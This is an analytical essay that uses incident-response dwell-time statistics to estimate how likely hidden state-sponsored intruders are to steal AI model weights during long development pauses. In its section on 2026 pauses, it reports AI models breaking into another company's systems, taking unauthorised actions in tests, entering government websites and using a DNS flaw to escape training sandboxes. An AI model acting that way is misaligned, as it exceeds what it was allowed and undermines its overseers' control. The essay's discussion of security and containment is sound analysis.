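# Intrusion dwell times of state-sponsored hackers and what they imply for long AI pauses

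## Dwell time and the argument about long AI pauses

Dwell time is the number of days from an intruder's first access to a computer network until someone detects the intrusion. Security firms track it as a rough measure of how long hackers can work undisturbed. State-sponsored groups, which hack for a government or on its behalf, have gone undetected for months and sometimes years. This matters to the debate over pausing AI development, in which some researchers want developers to stop training more capable models for a long time and some company heads want them at least to slow down. A developer that stops training still has its existing models. A hacker who is already inside its network, or who gets in during the pause, has the rest of the pause to find those models and copy them out. How much danger a long pause adds in this way is an open question.

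In an invented example, on 1 March a hacker in a foreign intelligence service finds a flaw in a company's VPN appliance, the device employees use to connect from home, and uses it to run commands on one machine inside the network. This gives the hacker a foothold, which is working, hidden access to some part of the network, though not necessarily the part that holds anything worth taking. Over the next week, the hacker steals an administrator's password and sets up a second way in. The hacker now has persistence, the ability to keep access through reboots, password changes and updates. Little happens until May, when the hacker works out which server stores the product designs. The hacker then starts exfiltration, which means copying data out of the victim's network, and by 20 June has copied the last of the designs to a computer abroad. On 29 September, an engineer notices a login by a colleague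 who is on leave, and the security team uncovers the rest of the intrusion.

The dwell time in this case is 212 days, but the theft was over after 111. Dwell time runs until somebody notices the intrusion, so it may include long stretches in which the intruder does nothing or has already finished. It therefore doesn't measure how long a hacker needs to steal something.

### What a thief gets from model weights

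Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. To produce the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at a given time, a developer pays for chips, electricity, data, staff and many failed experiments. The weights are stored as files, and a thief who copies them gets most of what that money bought. The thief still lacks the developer's training code and its researchers' know-how, and needs many chips to run the model at scale, so the developer keeps some of its advantage.

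Most other stolen data is less useful to a thief than model weights, or loses its value sooner. A thief with blueprints for a jet engine still has to learn how to cast the turbine blades, and a bank can cancel stolen card numbers. Stolen weights run on someone else's hardware, where the developer can't monitor them or shut them down, and the thief can train the model further, for instance to stop it refusing dangerous requests. Catching the intruder on day 212, after the weights have been copied, does not undo the theft.

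A stolen model loses value once the thief's own country can train one as good. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that US frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, on the forum LessWrong). On that estimate, a theft would save a Chinese developer up to about a year. One commenter under the post, RogerDearnaley, suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI have made it harder for Chinese companies to "distil" their models, which means training a new model on an existing one's outputs, and that guarding the weights matters more as a result. The comment gives no figures, but if it is right about distillation, the motive for theft is growing.

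### The argument in four premises

The worry about long pauses comes down to this:

1. A capable state has, or will gain, a foothold at a leading AI developer.
2. Such footholds can stay hidden for months or years.
3. Time lets an intruder turn a foothold into access to the weights.
4. A pause keeps a valuable model in place for that time.

Therefore a longer pause carries more risk of theft.

If the premises hold, the risk of theft depends heavily on the length of the pause. Suppose, for illustration, that an intruder with a foothold has a constant 2 percent chance each month of stealing the weights. Over *n* months the chance of a theft is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 1 percent for two weeks, 22 percent for a year and 52 percent for three years. Nobody knows the real monthly chance, and there is no reason for it to be constant. An intruder might need only a weekend, or might spend years in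 the payroll system behind a barrier that more time doesn't help them get past.

Each premise needs a different kind of evidence. The evidence that states have footholds at AI developers comes from disclosed breaches, official warnings and assessments of the developers' security, though disclosed breaches omit those by the best intruders. How long footholds stay hidden is much better documented. Incident responders, the specialists whom victims call in after a breach, publish yearly medians (14 days for intrusions of all kinds, 122 for espionage), and investigators have described individual cases that lasted more than a year, such as SolarWinds and Volt Typhoon. Whether time gets an intruder from a foothold to the weights depends on engineering: where the developer keeps the weights, which accounts can read them, and whether an egress limit caps how much data may leave the system in a given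 time. It also depends on when a hidden attacker would choose to act, which theorists have modeled formally.

The remaining premise, that a pause keeps a valuable model in place, looks like the safest of the four, but it also holds without a pause. A developer that never pauses has its strongest model on its servers all year too, and it adds a stronger one every few months. So the argument works well enough for comparing a long pause with a short one. Comparing a pause with no pause also requires knowing how the model's value changes in the meantime and what the defenders do with the time. The pauses of 2026 give some idea of what defenders do.

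### Pauses and slowdown proposals in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal OpenAI test. Separately, OpenAI had early evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused part of its development over safety.

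The announcement describes fixes meant to stop models from breaking out and doesn't mention protecting weights. OpenAI began to require stronger isolation for code that models write, and it put up network barriers so that one compromised service would not by itself open a route to the internet or to other internal networks. It also cut back standing privileges and worked on collecting better security logs. Many of these changes would also hinder a human intruder, so someone with a foothold in an OpenAI research cluster probably had a harder time in September than in July. The new monitoring, which adds roughly 20 percent to the compute needed to run the models it covers, is less help because it tracks what models do, not what a hacker does after logging in with an engineer's valid password.

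Nolan (2026) reported on 2 September, in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that Anthropic had also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic had been moving about 150 product engineers to security work since April, and it had cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. It presented the traffic restriction as part of its response to misbehaving models, but it is also a measure one would take against exfiltration, since a thief who has found the weights still needs a way to send them out. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that "serious preventative controls" still seemed to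 be missing.

By then the discussion had moved to a coordinated slowdown. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism for one. At a staff meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival companies, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a three-step plan: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democracies, and then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" before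 models reach critical levels of capability. His two reasons, neither of which was theft by a foreign state, were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and that a more capable swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage.

Other company heads agreed quickly. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right" within hours, and Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps, according to *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that presents the episode as a bid to lock in market dominance. The article also cites the Wall Street Journal as reporting that Anthropic had not paused or slowed its own work, which is hard to reconcile with the several-week pause Anthropic had disclosed at the start of the month. President Trump opposed slowing down, telling reporters that the US was leading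 China and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*.

Beijing was hostile too. Amodei had also asked Washington to stop selling powerful AI chips to China, and *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that the US wants "technological hegemony" in AI. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, spoke of fear-mongering and confrontation. This reaction matters more to the question of theft than Musk's approval does. If US developers stopped for a year while Chinese ones kept training, the Chinese models would close most or all of a gap of 6 to 12 months, and a stolen US model would be worth less every month. If both countries stopped, as most advocates would prefer, a stolen model would keep its edge for as long as the deal held, so the weights would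 stay worth stealing for longer.

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again on 20 September. It had disclosed cases in which AI agents went beyond their instructions, some of them by getting into government websites, and it said that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. On 28 September it also held back the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) explains that experimental models had used a flaw in DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, to reach outside services. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October and said that it now barred internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier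 AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Like the earlier fix, this one was meant for escaping models but also closes a route that a thief could use. The headings of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November, have the same emphasis: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

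Anthropic said at the end of November that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first long stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The delay was "primarily" to improve "the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment", according to Amodei's second essay that StanislavKrym quotes. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that he was ready to extend it, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on pushing the frontier to projects that included alignment.

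This delay helps defenders, whereas the argument about theft is that long pauses help thieves. Anthropic is using the six weeks to build defences before the model exists, so there are no new weights to steal during that time. (The older Claude models stay in service and on the servers throughout.) A developer that finishes a model and then stops is in a different position, because its best weights already exist and can be stolen. Amodei's second essay also describes a small pause of that kind. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable. Outsiders can't easily check how much of this is real. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and was moving on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway.

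These stoppages were all short. OpenAI's lasted two weeks and 11 days, Anthropic's several weeks, and the pretraining delay is six weeks so far. People who want far more time regard them as close to symbolic. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) estimated that the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues, though he thought the model behind that estimate gave a slightly low figure. He thinks "many years of slowdown are required" to make the risk very small. He wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and governments to use the time to negotiate an international deal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible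 and undesirable".

The argument about theft concerns the kind of long pause Lifland has in mind, which no leading developer has tried. A six-week pause is about a third of the 122-day median dwell time for espionage, while the "extra year or two" in Amodei's first essay is three to six times that median. The short pauses are also too recent to test the argument. An intruder who entered OpenAI's network on 18 August and stayed hidden for exactly the median time would be discovered on 18 December 2026, so the absence of a known intrusion in early December is weak evidence that nobody got in.

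## What incident-response statistics show

The medians quoted so far, 14 days for all intrusions and 122 days for espionage, come from *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Mandiant's yearly medians go back to 2011, when the figure for all intrusions was 416 days. It is unclear how much of the drop to 14 days reflects shorter espionage intrusions, because the mix of attacks in the sample also changed over that period.

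### How Mandiant measures dwell time

Mandiant's statistics cover intrusions that it investigated for clients and classed as targeted attacks. Its 2026 report draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigation in 2025. The percentages for industries and dwell times all correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 412, so the sample probably contained 412 investigations. The sample isn't random, because companies have little reason to call Mandiant about intruders their own staff remove quickly and can't call about intruders they never notice.

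Dwell time runs from the first evidence of malicious activity until the victim learns of the intrusion from its own security team, an outside body such as the police, or the attacker's ransom note. Investigators have to reconstruct the starting date, which SecurityWeek, covering an earlier edition, called the "assumed initial intrusion". They rely heavily on logs, which many organisations keep for only 90 days. If an intruder enters on 1 January and the victim notices on 1 September, the true dwell time is 243 days, but investigators may have to record 90 if the oldest surviving trace is 90 days old. Errors of this kind reduce the recorded dwell time of long intrusions but not short ones.

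Dwell time also excludes the period between detection and removal. In its *M-Trends* report on 2011, Mandiant advised victims to prepare without alerting the intruder and then cut off all access in one concentrated effort. An intruder may therefore keep working for a while after being detected.

Mandiant reports the median dwell time, which describes the typical intrusion better than the average, which a few extreme cases would dominate. If nine intrusions last 10 days each and a tenth lasts 2,000, the median is 10 days and the average is 209. For a long AI pause, though, the tenth intrusion is the main concern, and the median would still be 10 days if that intrusion had lasted only 20.

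### The fall from 416 days to 14

The table gives Mandiant's medians in days. The fourth column includes attackers' ransom notes as well as warnings from police, security companies and other outsiders.

| Year | All intrusions | Victim found the intruder | Others told the victim | Share that victims found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | – | – | 6% |
| 2012 | 243 | – | – | 37% |
| 2013 | 229 | – | – | 33% |
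| 2014 | 205 | – | – | 31% |
| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 320 | 47% |
| 2016 | 99 | 80 | 107 | 53% |
| 2017 | 101 | 57.5 | 186 | 62% |
| 2018 | 78 | 50.5 | 184 | 59% |
| 2019 | 56 | 30 | 141 | 47% |
| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 73 | 59% |
| 2021 | 21 | 18 | 28 | 53% |
| 2022 | 16 | 13 | 19 | 37% |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 13 | 46% |
| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 25 | 52% |

The year labels are approximate. The 2020 figure covers October 2019 to September 2020, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Attacker Dwell Time Drops to Just 24 Days*, and the 2021 figure covers the following 15 months, according to Google Cloud (2022). Medians also differed widely by region in the earlier years. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2018* (2018) put the 2017 median at 75.5 days in the Americas and 498 in Asia-Pacific. By 2025 the regional medians were much closer, at 12 days in the Americas, 15 in Japan and Asia-Pacific,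 and 20 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

Nearly all the attackers in the 2011 sample had a reason to stay hidden. The cases were mainly economic espionage and crime for profit, and 94 percent of the victims learned of the intrusion from outsiders. A government agency alerted one victim, an electronics manufacturer. The attackers had been inside for two years and had replaced their malware every six months. Thieves of payment-card data had once taken what they could and left, but by 2011 Mandiant saw most of them installing backdoors so that they could keep stealing new data.

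A ransomware group locks the victim's files and demands payment, which reveals the intrusion and ends the dwell time. Ransomware rose from 14 percent of Mandiant's investigations in 2019 to 25 percent in 2020, according to Urgent Communications' *Global dwell time drops as ransomware attacks accelerate* (2021). The median dwell time in 2020 was 5 days for ransomware, 45 days for all other intrusions, and 24 days overall. Mandiant acknowledged in *M-Trends 2022* (2022) that ransomware had helped bring the median down.

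An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a firm investigates five espionage cases in one year, with dwell times of 40, 80, 120, 200 and 400 days. The median is 120 days. The next year, it investigates five espionage cases with the same dwell times, plus six ransomware cases of 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 9 days. The median of all eleven is 9 days. The firm could report that its median dwell time fell by more than 90 percent, even though dwell times in espionage cases did not change.

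In Mandiant's real data, ransomware accounts for only part of the fall. It made up 13 percent of investigations in 2025, about the same as in 2019, yet the median went from 56 days to 14 between those years. Without the ransomware cases, the 2025 median would still lie somewhere between 8 and 30 days, because victims learned of 40.5 percent of the remaining intrusions within a week and of another 18.7 percent within a month. The comparable figure for 2020 was 45 days. So the other intrusions got shorter as well. (Ransomware intrusions got longer, from a median of 5 days to 9.)

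Better detection probably explains a good deal of this. Victims who found the intruder themselves took 56 days in 2015 and 9 in 2025. Ransomware can't explain the low 2025 figure, since victims who discovered a ransomware intrusion themselves took longer, 12 days. But progress has been less steady than the headline median suggests. Victims found 52 percent of intrusions themselves in 2025, up from 43 percent the year before but below the 62 percent of 2017. The non-ransomware group also includes other crimes in which attackers reveal themselves. In 10 percent of the 2025 investigations, attackers stole data and threatened to publish it, without locking any files. Only a series of medians for espionage alone would show whether defenders now catch spies faster than they did in 2011.

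### The long cases

The full distribution is more useful for the question of pauses. In 2025, 5.6 percent of intrusions went undetected for between six months and a year, 5.8 percent for between one and five years, and 0.2 percent for five years or more. If the sample was 412 cases, those shares correspond to about 23, 24 and 1 cases. Google Cloud has written that some state-sponsored spies remained undetected for over five years, but the 2025 data appears to include only one intrusion that long.

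About one in nine intrusions therefore lasted more than six months, and about one in seventeen lasted more than a year. None of the ransomware cases lasted more than a year. In 2018, 32 percent of intrusions had lasted more than six months, so long cases now make up a much smaller share of Mandiant's work. That could mean there are fewer long cases or more short ones. In the invented sample, the share of cases lasting over six months falls from two in five to two in eleven even though the espionage cases don't change.

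### Espionage in the 2025 data

The median dwell time for detected espionage intrusions in 2025 was 122 days. Mandiant reports that these hackers stay hidden by using the victim's own software and valid accounts instead of malware (known as "living off the land"), deleting their traces, and making anything they do install look like a legitimate product. Some campaigns lasted far longer. Intrusions involving a backdoor called BRICKSTORM averaged 393 days.

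Mandiant found the same median dwell time, 122 days, for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false or stolen identities and pass their wages to the regime. Their dwell time is roughly the length of their employment, and in several cases it was more than a year. They don't need to break in, because the victim gives them a laptop and a password. Their long stays show that an employer can go for months without noticing that a worker is not who they claim to be. But most of these workers seem to be after a salary, and a long stay is not evidence that they could have reached anything well guarded.

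Espionage groups made up about 46 of the 288 threat clusters that Mandiant encountered in 2025, or 16 percent, up from 8 percent in 2024. A threat cluster is a set of hacking activity that analysts attribute to the same actor. The share of intrusions that were espionage could be higher or lower, since one group may break into dozens of companies and another into only one. Analysts couldn't determine the motive of a further 37 percent of clusters, and some of those may also have been espionage groups.

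The overall median most likely rose from 11 days to 14 because more of the intruders were spies. In the executive edition of its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), Mandiant attributes the rise largely to espionage and North Korean workers, and says it responded to enough long intrusions to move the median. Kutscher (2026) gives a slightly different explanation in *M-Trends 2026*, a blog post announcing the report, that attackers have become more sophisticated, especially at evading defences. The distribution fits the first explanation better. The share of intrusions lasting more than six months fell from 13.4 percent to 11.6 percent, while the share lasting between a week and six months grew, and an espionage case of typical length falls in that middle range.

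The 122-day median probably understates the total stay of an intruder who is *already inside* when a pause begins. Long intrusions cover more days, so the intruders present on any given day are disproportionately those who stay a long time. In the example of the five invented spies, the stays add up to 840 days, and the two longest account for 600 of those. If the spies arrived at random times, a spy present on a randomly chosen day has a 71 percent chance of being one of the two who stay longest. The average total stay of a spy found this way is 265 days, more than twice the median of 120. Mandiant counts each intrusion once, which is the right way to describe a year's cases but not to estimate how long the intruders present on a given day will stay.

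### Who raises the alarm

In 2015, the median time to discover an intrusion was 56 days for victims who found it themselves and 320 days for victims who learned of it from someone else. (SC Media's *Companies quicker to detect breaches, hackers more aggressive* gave the second figure as 319.5 days and called both averages, but Mandiant's table lists them as medians.) Selection explains part of the gap, because companies with good monitoring catch intruders early and land in the first group, while the others don't find out until the police or a security firm finds evidence elsewhere, perhaps while investigating another victim.

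Ransom notes made the gap seem to have closed by 2024, when the median was 10 days for victims who found the intruder themselves and 11 for those told by someone else. Google Cloud split the second group and found that victims heard from their attackers after 5 days and from outside bodies, such as the police or a security firm, after 26. In 2025 the figures were 7 and 26 days, against 9 for victims who found the intruder themselves, so a warning from an outside body still took nearly three times as long as a company's own discovery.

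Spies don't announce themselves with a ransom demand, so a company with a spy in its network has to notice by itself or hear from an outsider. Outsiders were the first to raise the alarm in only 34 percent of all the 2025 investigations. An AI developer can improve its chances of noticing an intrusion by spending money on monitoring, but it has much less influence over whether an outsider warns it.

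### Thefts that take an hour

Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports each year on how quickly attackers steal data. In the fastest cases in its 2026 report, attackers went from entry to data theft in 72 minutes. Mandiant's median dwell time for espionage intrusions is about 2,400 times as long.

The two figures are compatible because Unit 42 measures the time until the data leaves, while Mandiant measures the time until somebody notices the intrusion. Unit 42's figure also describes the fastest cases in its sample, and Mandiant's is a median.

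Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting business, describes a split in 2025 between criminals who work for immediate impact and spies who work for persistence. Among criminals, one group often breaks in and passes its access to a second group, which carries out the attack. The median time between the break-in and the hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. This figure doesn't measure how soon criminals find what they want.

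Mandiant and Palo Alto Networks both sell protection against the attacks they count. SecurityBrief's *Google Mandiant report spots faster, stealthier cyberattacks* (2026) notes that Google released *M-Trends 2026* together with updates to its security products, and Kutscher's post recommends several of the company's services. Mandiant removes details that would identify its clients, so outsiders can't check the individual cases. A security vendor has an obvious reason to put 22 seconds and 72 minutes in its headlines, but less reason to invent a median dwell time that fell for most of 15 years, so the long series is probably more trustworthy. Its weakness is that the sample depends on who hires Mandiant and what has happened to them.

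The median of 122 days for espionage is weak evidence that stealing model weights would take that long. Spies often stay for months because the information they want keeps changing. In 2025, Mandiant found a Chinese espionage group going through the mailboxes of software developers, system administrators and people whose work touched on China's economic interests. Old emails go out of date, so such a group has good reason to stay. Someone stealing model weights needs only one complete copy until the developer trains a better model. If a thief already inside the network needed only hours, a longer pause would add risk mainly by giving other intruders time to break in.

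## Estimating the intruders who have not been found

A developer about to pause needs to know how likely it is that a spy is already in its network, and how much longer that spy would stay hidden. Mandiant's medians give neither number, because they cover only discovered intrusions at companies that then hired Mandiant. Insurers that cover hacking face a similar problem. According to *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023), they have become less certain whether hackers are already inside a new client's network. If a policy covers any breach discovered during its term, the insurer also pays for a breach that began the year before. A developer likewise starts a pause with any intruders already in its network.

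### Which way the biases push

Some intrusions are never detected. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) notes that an incident enters the data only after someone detects, reports and records it, and that companies have little incentive to report. The missing cases make intrusions look rarer than they are. They probably also make intrusions look shorter, because an undetected spy can stay for years, although a thief who leaves within a weekend may also go unnoticed.

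An average dwell time can mislead because it leaves out intruders who have not been caught. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) models how long an organisation takes to catch a malicious insider with honeypots, which are decoy systems that honest employees have no reason to touch. In the model, suspicion grows in stages, and the average time to detection is finite only if every possible path through the stages can end in detection. A path that can't end in detection adds nothing to the average among insiders caught so far. Similarly, if defenders catch nine hackers in ten after an average of 100 days and never catch the tenth, their records will show an average of 100 days however long the tenth stays.

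Ongoing intrusions are also missing, but only until someone finds them. Sangari and Dallal (2022), in *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, studied the effect on databases of publicly reported incidents. An incident from three months ago can appear in such a database only if it became public within three months, so recent incidents look rarer and quicker to surface than they are. To correct for this, they divide the number of incidents reported so far by the share that normally becomes public in that time. If 20 intrusions from a year ago have surfaced, and 40 percent normally surface within a year, the estimate is 50. In their data, the correction turned an apparent recent fall in incidents into a rise.

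The correction is least reliable for long delays, because few incidents are old enough to show them and the pattern of delays changed over the years. When Sangari and Dallal used the method to predict the next year's counts, predictions from the 2017 data were too low for recent months, and those from the 2018 data were mostly too high. *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (2024) addresses the same problem but leaves out delays of more than a year, which matter most for a long pause.

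Mandiant groups intrusions by year of investigation, not year of entry, which avoids this problem as long as the number of new intrusions is steady. If the number is growing, long intrusions are underrepresented. Suppose the number of new intrusions doubles every year, and half are found immediately and half after exactly two years. The two-year intrusions found in 2025 began in 2023, when there were a quarter as many new intrusions as in 2025. They make up only a fifth of the cases found in 2025, even though half of all intrusions last two years.

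Lost start dates also make intrusions look shorter. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average stay was 393 days. In many cases this was longer than the victims kept their logs, and traces of the original break-in were gone. Some intruders also clear logs and disguise changes to files, which Mandiant says makes the timeline of a theft nearly impossible to reconstruct. The Hacker News (2026) described a case in which investigators could say only that the break-in had happened "at least 18 months" before discovery. That intruder came back after the first clean-up, so the dwell time would have missed part of the stay even with a correct start date.

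The start date of an intrusion can be uncertain by years. In May and June 2023, a Chinese group read the email of senior US officials using a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The key let the group forge proof that it was a legitimate user. According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), Microsoft did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks, but it could have stolen the key at any time in the preceding seven years.

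Many records contain no usable duration. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, looked at 1,795 hacking and malware incidents in a public database and found an exact discovery time for only 150. Those incidents took an average of 198 days to discover, but about 72 percent of them were discovered sooner.

Other errors make dwell times look too long. Mandiant's sample leaves out many intrusions that were caught quickly, so a developer with excellent monitoring might do better than the published medians. Some recorded stays include months after the intruder had gone. In several cases, Yoder and colleagues found the BRICKSTORM malware only in old backups because it was no longer on the live systems. Charles Carmakal, chief technology officer of Mandiant's consulting arm, said the malware might have been in a network for a year and a half and then disappeared months before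 anyone looked, according to CyberScoop's *Brickstorm malware powering ‘next-level’ Chinese cyberespionage campaign*.

For state-sponsored intruders, the missing cases and lost start dates probably matter more than these errors. The published dwell times are therefore more likely too short than too long, but nobody has the data to say by how much.

### How many intrusions nobody finds

Researchers can estimate how many cases are missing from all of several lists from how much the lists overlap. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Suppose the police know of 40 attacks, insurers know of 30, and 12 attacks are on both lists. The insurers know of 30 percent of the attacks on the police list. If they also know of 30 percent of all attacks, there were 100 in total, and 42 are on neither list.

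Meurs, Junger and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks*, applied the method to Dutch businesses. They combined police reports, an incident-response company's records and the leak sites where attackers publish stolen data. The three lists contained 57 attacks on large companies between 2019 and 2022. They estimated that another 81 attacks, or 59 percent of the total, were on none of the lists, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 55 to 123. The choice of model mattered even more. In the paper's January 2025 draft, allowing for a direct link between police reports and leak sites raised the estimate from 81 to 169.

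Ransomware victims know they were attacked, so most of the missing cases are ones that victims noticed but kept quiet. Nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate for state espionage. Such an estimate would probably be too low, because a spy who evades one kind of detection is likely to evade others, and the method can't count spies who have no chance of appearing on any list.

Researchers can also search old records for attacks that went unnoticed at the time. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, did this for attacks on software flaws that were not yet public. They took malware that antivirus companies had since identified and checked when it had first appeared on 11 million computers running Symantec's software. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had known were exploited that early. The attacks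 lasted 312 days on average before the flaw became public. Bilge and Dumitras treat their durations as lower bounds because their records began only in 2008. The 312-day average covers all use of a flaw against any victim, so it isn't one intruder's dwell time.

Symantec's own analysts had counted 43 such flaws over the same four years. If all 7 of the already known flaws in the study were among those 43, capture-recapture gives a total of about 110, with about half on neither list. The estimate is rough because the search could not detect several kinds of attack and the data is about 15 years old.

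Authorised break-ins avoid the problem of lost start dates because the testers know when they got in. In 2023, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, imitated a state-sponsored group in a test at another federal agency. SecurityWeek reported that that agency's security team had noticed nothing by the time CISA told them, five months after the test began. A three-month CISA test in 2022 also went unnoticed at a large critical-infrastructure organisation with mature defences, according to The Record's *CISA red-teamed a 'large critical infrastructure organization' and didn't get caught*.

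These tests show only that detection would have taken more than five months in one case and more than three in the other. If intruders have a median dwell time of 122 days and the same chance of discovery every day, both teams would go unnoticed about 25 percent of the time. So the results are compatible with Mandiant's median for espionage. Two tests can't show much more, especially as CISA decides which ones to publicise.

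Victims may remain unaware even after a campaign becomes public. When Google described the BRICKSTORM campaign in September 2025, its researchers told CyberScoop that the hackers had used their access to technology companies to reach those companies' customers, many of whom did not yet know. One of the researchers, Austin Larsen, later said the campaign had affected dozens of US organisations, not counting those customers, CyberScoop reported. Carmakal expected to keep hearing about the campaign for one to two years as more companies searched their systems, according to Gizmodo.

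### Who is inside on the day a pause begins

As with the five invented spies, long intrusions make up a larger share of those under way on a given day than of all break-ins, and the difference is larger when most break-ins are short. Suppose that 90 percent of intrusions last 14 days on average and 10 percent last 393. (Both durations come from Mandiant's reports but are only illustrative here, and Mandiant's 14 is a median.) In 100 intrusions, the short ones add up to 90 × 14 = 1,260 days and the long ones to 10 × 393 = 3,930 days. The long ones, a tenth of all break-ins, therefore make up about 76 percent of the intrusions under way at any moment.

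Medical researchers get the same bias when they recruit patients who are already ill, as *Estimation for the Cox Model with Biased Sampling Data* (2022) explains. *Tree-based methods for length-biased survival data* (2025) describes the case in which new patients fall ill at random and at a steady average rate. The time a patient has already been ill then has the same distribution as the time still to come. If intrusions follow the same pattern, an intruder present on the first day of a pause is on average halfway through the stay. The five spies' average stay was 265 days when sampled this way, so about 132 days would remain on average, which is longer than the 120-day median for a spy who has just broken in.

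The number of intruders present follows from Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues:

average number present = arrivals per year × average stay in years

If 20 customers an hour enter a café and each stays for half an hour on average, the café has 10 customers in it on average. Likewise, if spies get into a developer's network once every four years on average and stay for 393 days, or 1.08 years, the average number present is 0.25 × 1.08 = 0.27. If the spies arrive independently and at random, the chance that at least one is inside on the day a pause begins is 1 − e⁻⁰·²⁷, or about 24 percent.

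Both inputs are illustrative, because AI developers don't publish how often spies get in and the 393 days come from intrusions with a single backdoor. The table gives the chance of at least one spy under other assumptions. A median stay of 122 days implies an average of 176 days if the chance of discovery is the same every day.

| Average stay | One break-in every 10 years | One every 4 years | One every year |
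|---|---|---|---|
| 176 days | 5% | 11% | 38% |
| 393 days | 10% | 24% | 66% |
| 730 days | 18% | 39% | 86% |

Little's law holds even if intruders don't arrive at random, but the percentages assume that they do. Arrivals could cluster, for example if one flaw in a popular VPN appliance let several groups in during the same week. If spies always came and went in pairs, the average number present could still be 0.27, but the chance that anyone was inside would drop from 24 to about 13 percent, because each intrusion would involve two of them.

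If nothing else changes, the average number of spies present at one time stays at 0.27 however long the pause lasts, because new arrivals replace those who leave or get caught. But the chance that at least one spy has been inside at some point during the pause grows from 24 percent on the first day to about 40 percent after one year and 54 percent after two.

### How long a hidden intruder stays hidden

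In the simplest model, defenders have the same chance of finding an intruder every day. The share of intruders still hidden after *t* days is then e^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the average stay in days. An intruder who has already been inside for a year can therefore expect to stay another *m* days, the same as one who arrived today.

If the median dwell time is 122 days, about 13 percent of spies are still hidden after one year and 2 percent after two. If the average is 393 days, the shares are about 40 and 16 percent. At that average, a developer with a 24 percent chance of having at least one spy inside when its pause starts has about a 10 percent chance that one of them is still hidden after a year, and 4 percent after two.

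Some intruders are much easier to find than others. Sangari and Dallal had to combine two curves to fit reporting delays, one for incidents that organisations discover almost immediately, which make up 8 to 18 percent of the total, and another for incidents that take much longer to surface. When clumsy and skilled spies break in at the same time, defenders tend to catch the clumsy ones early. The remaining spies are mostly skilled and so harder to find on average, even though no individual spy has become better at hiding.

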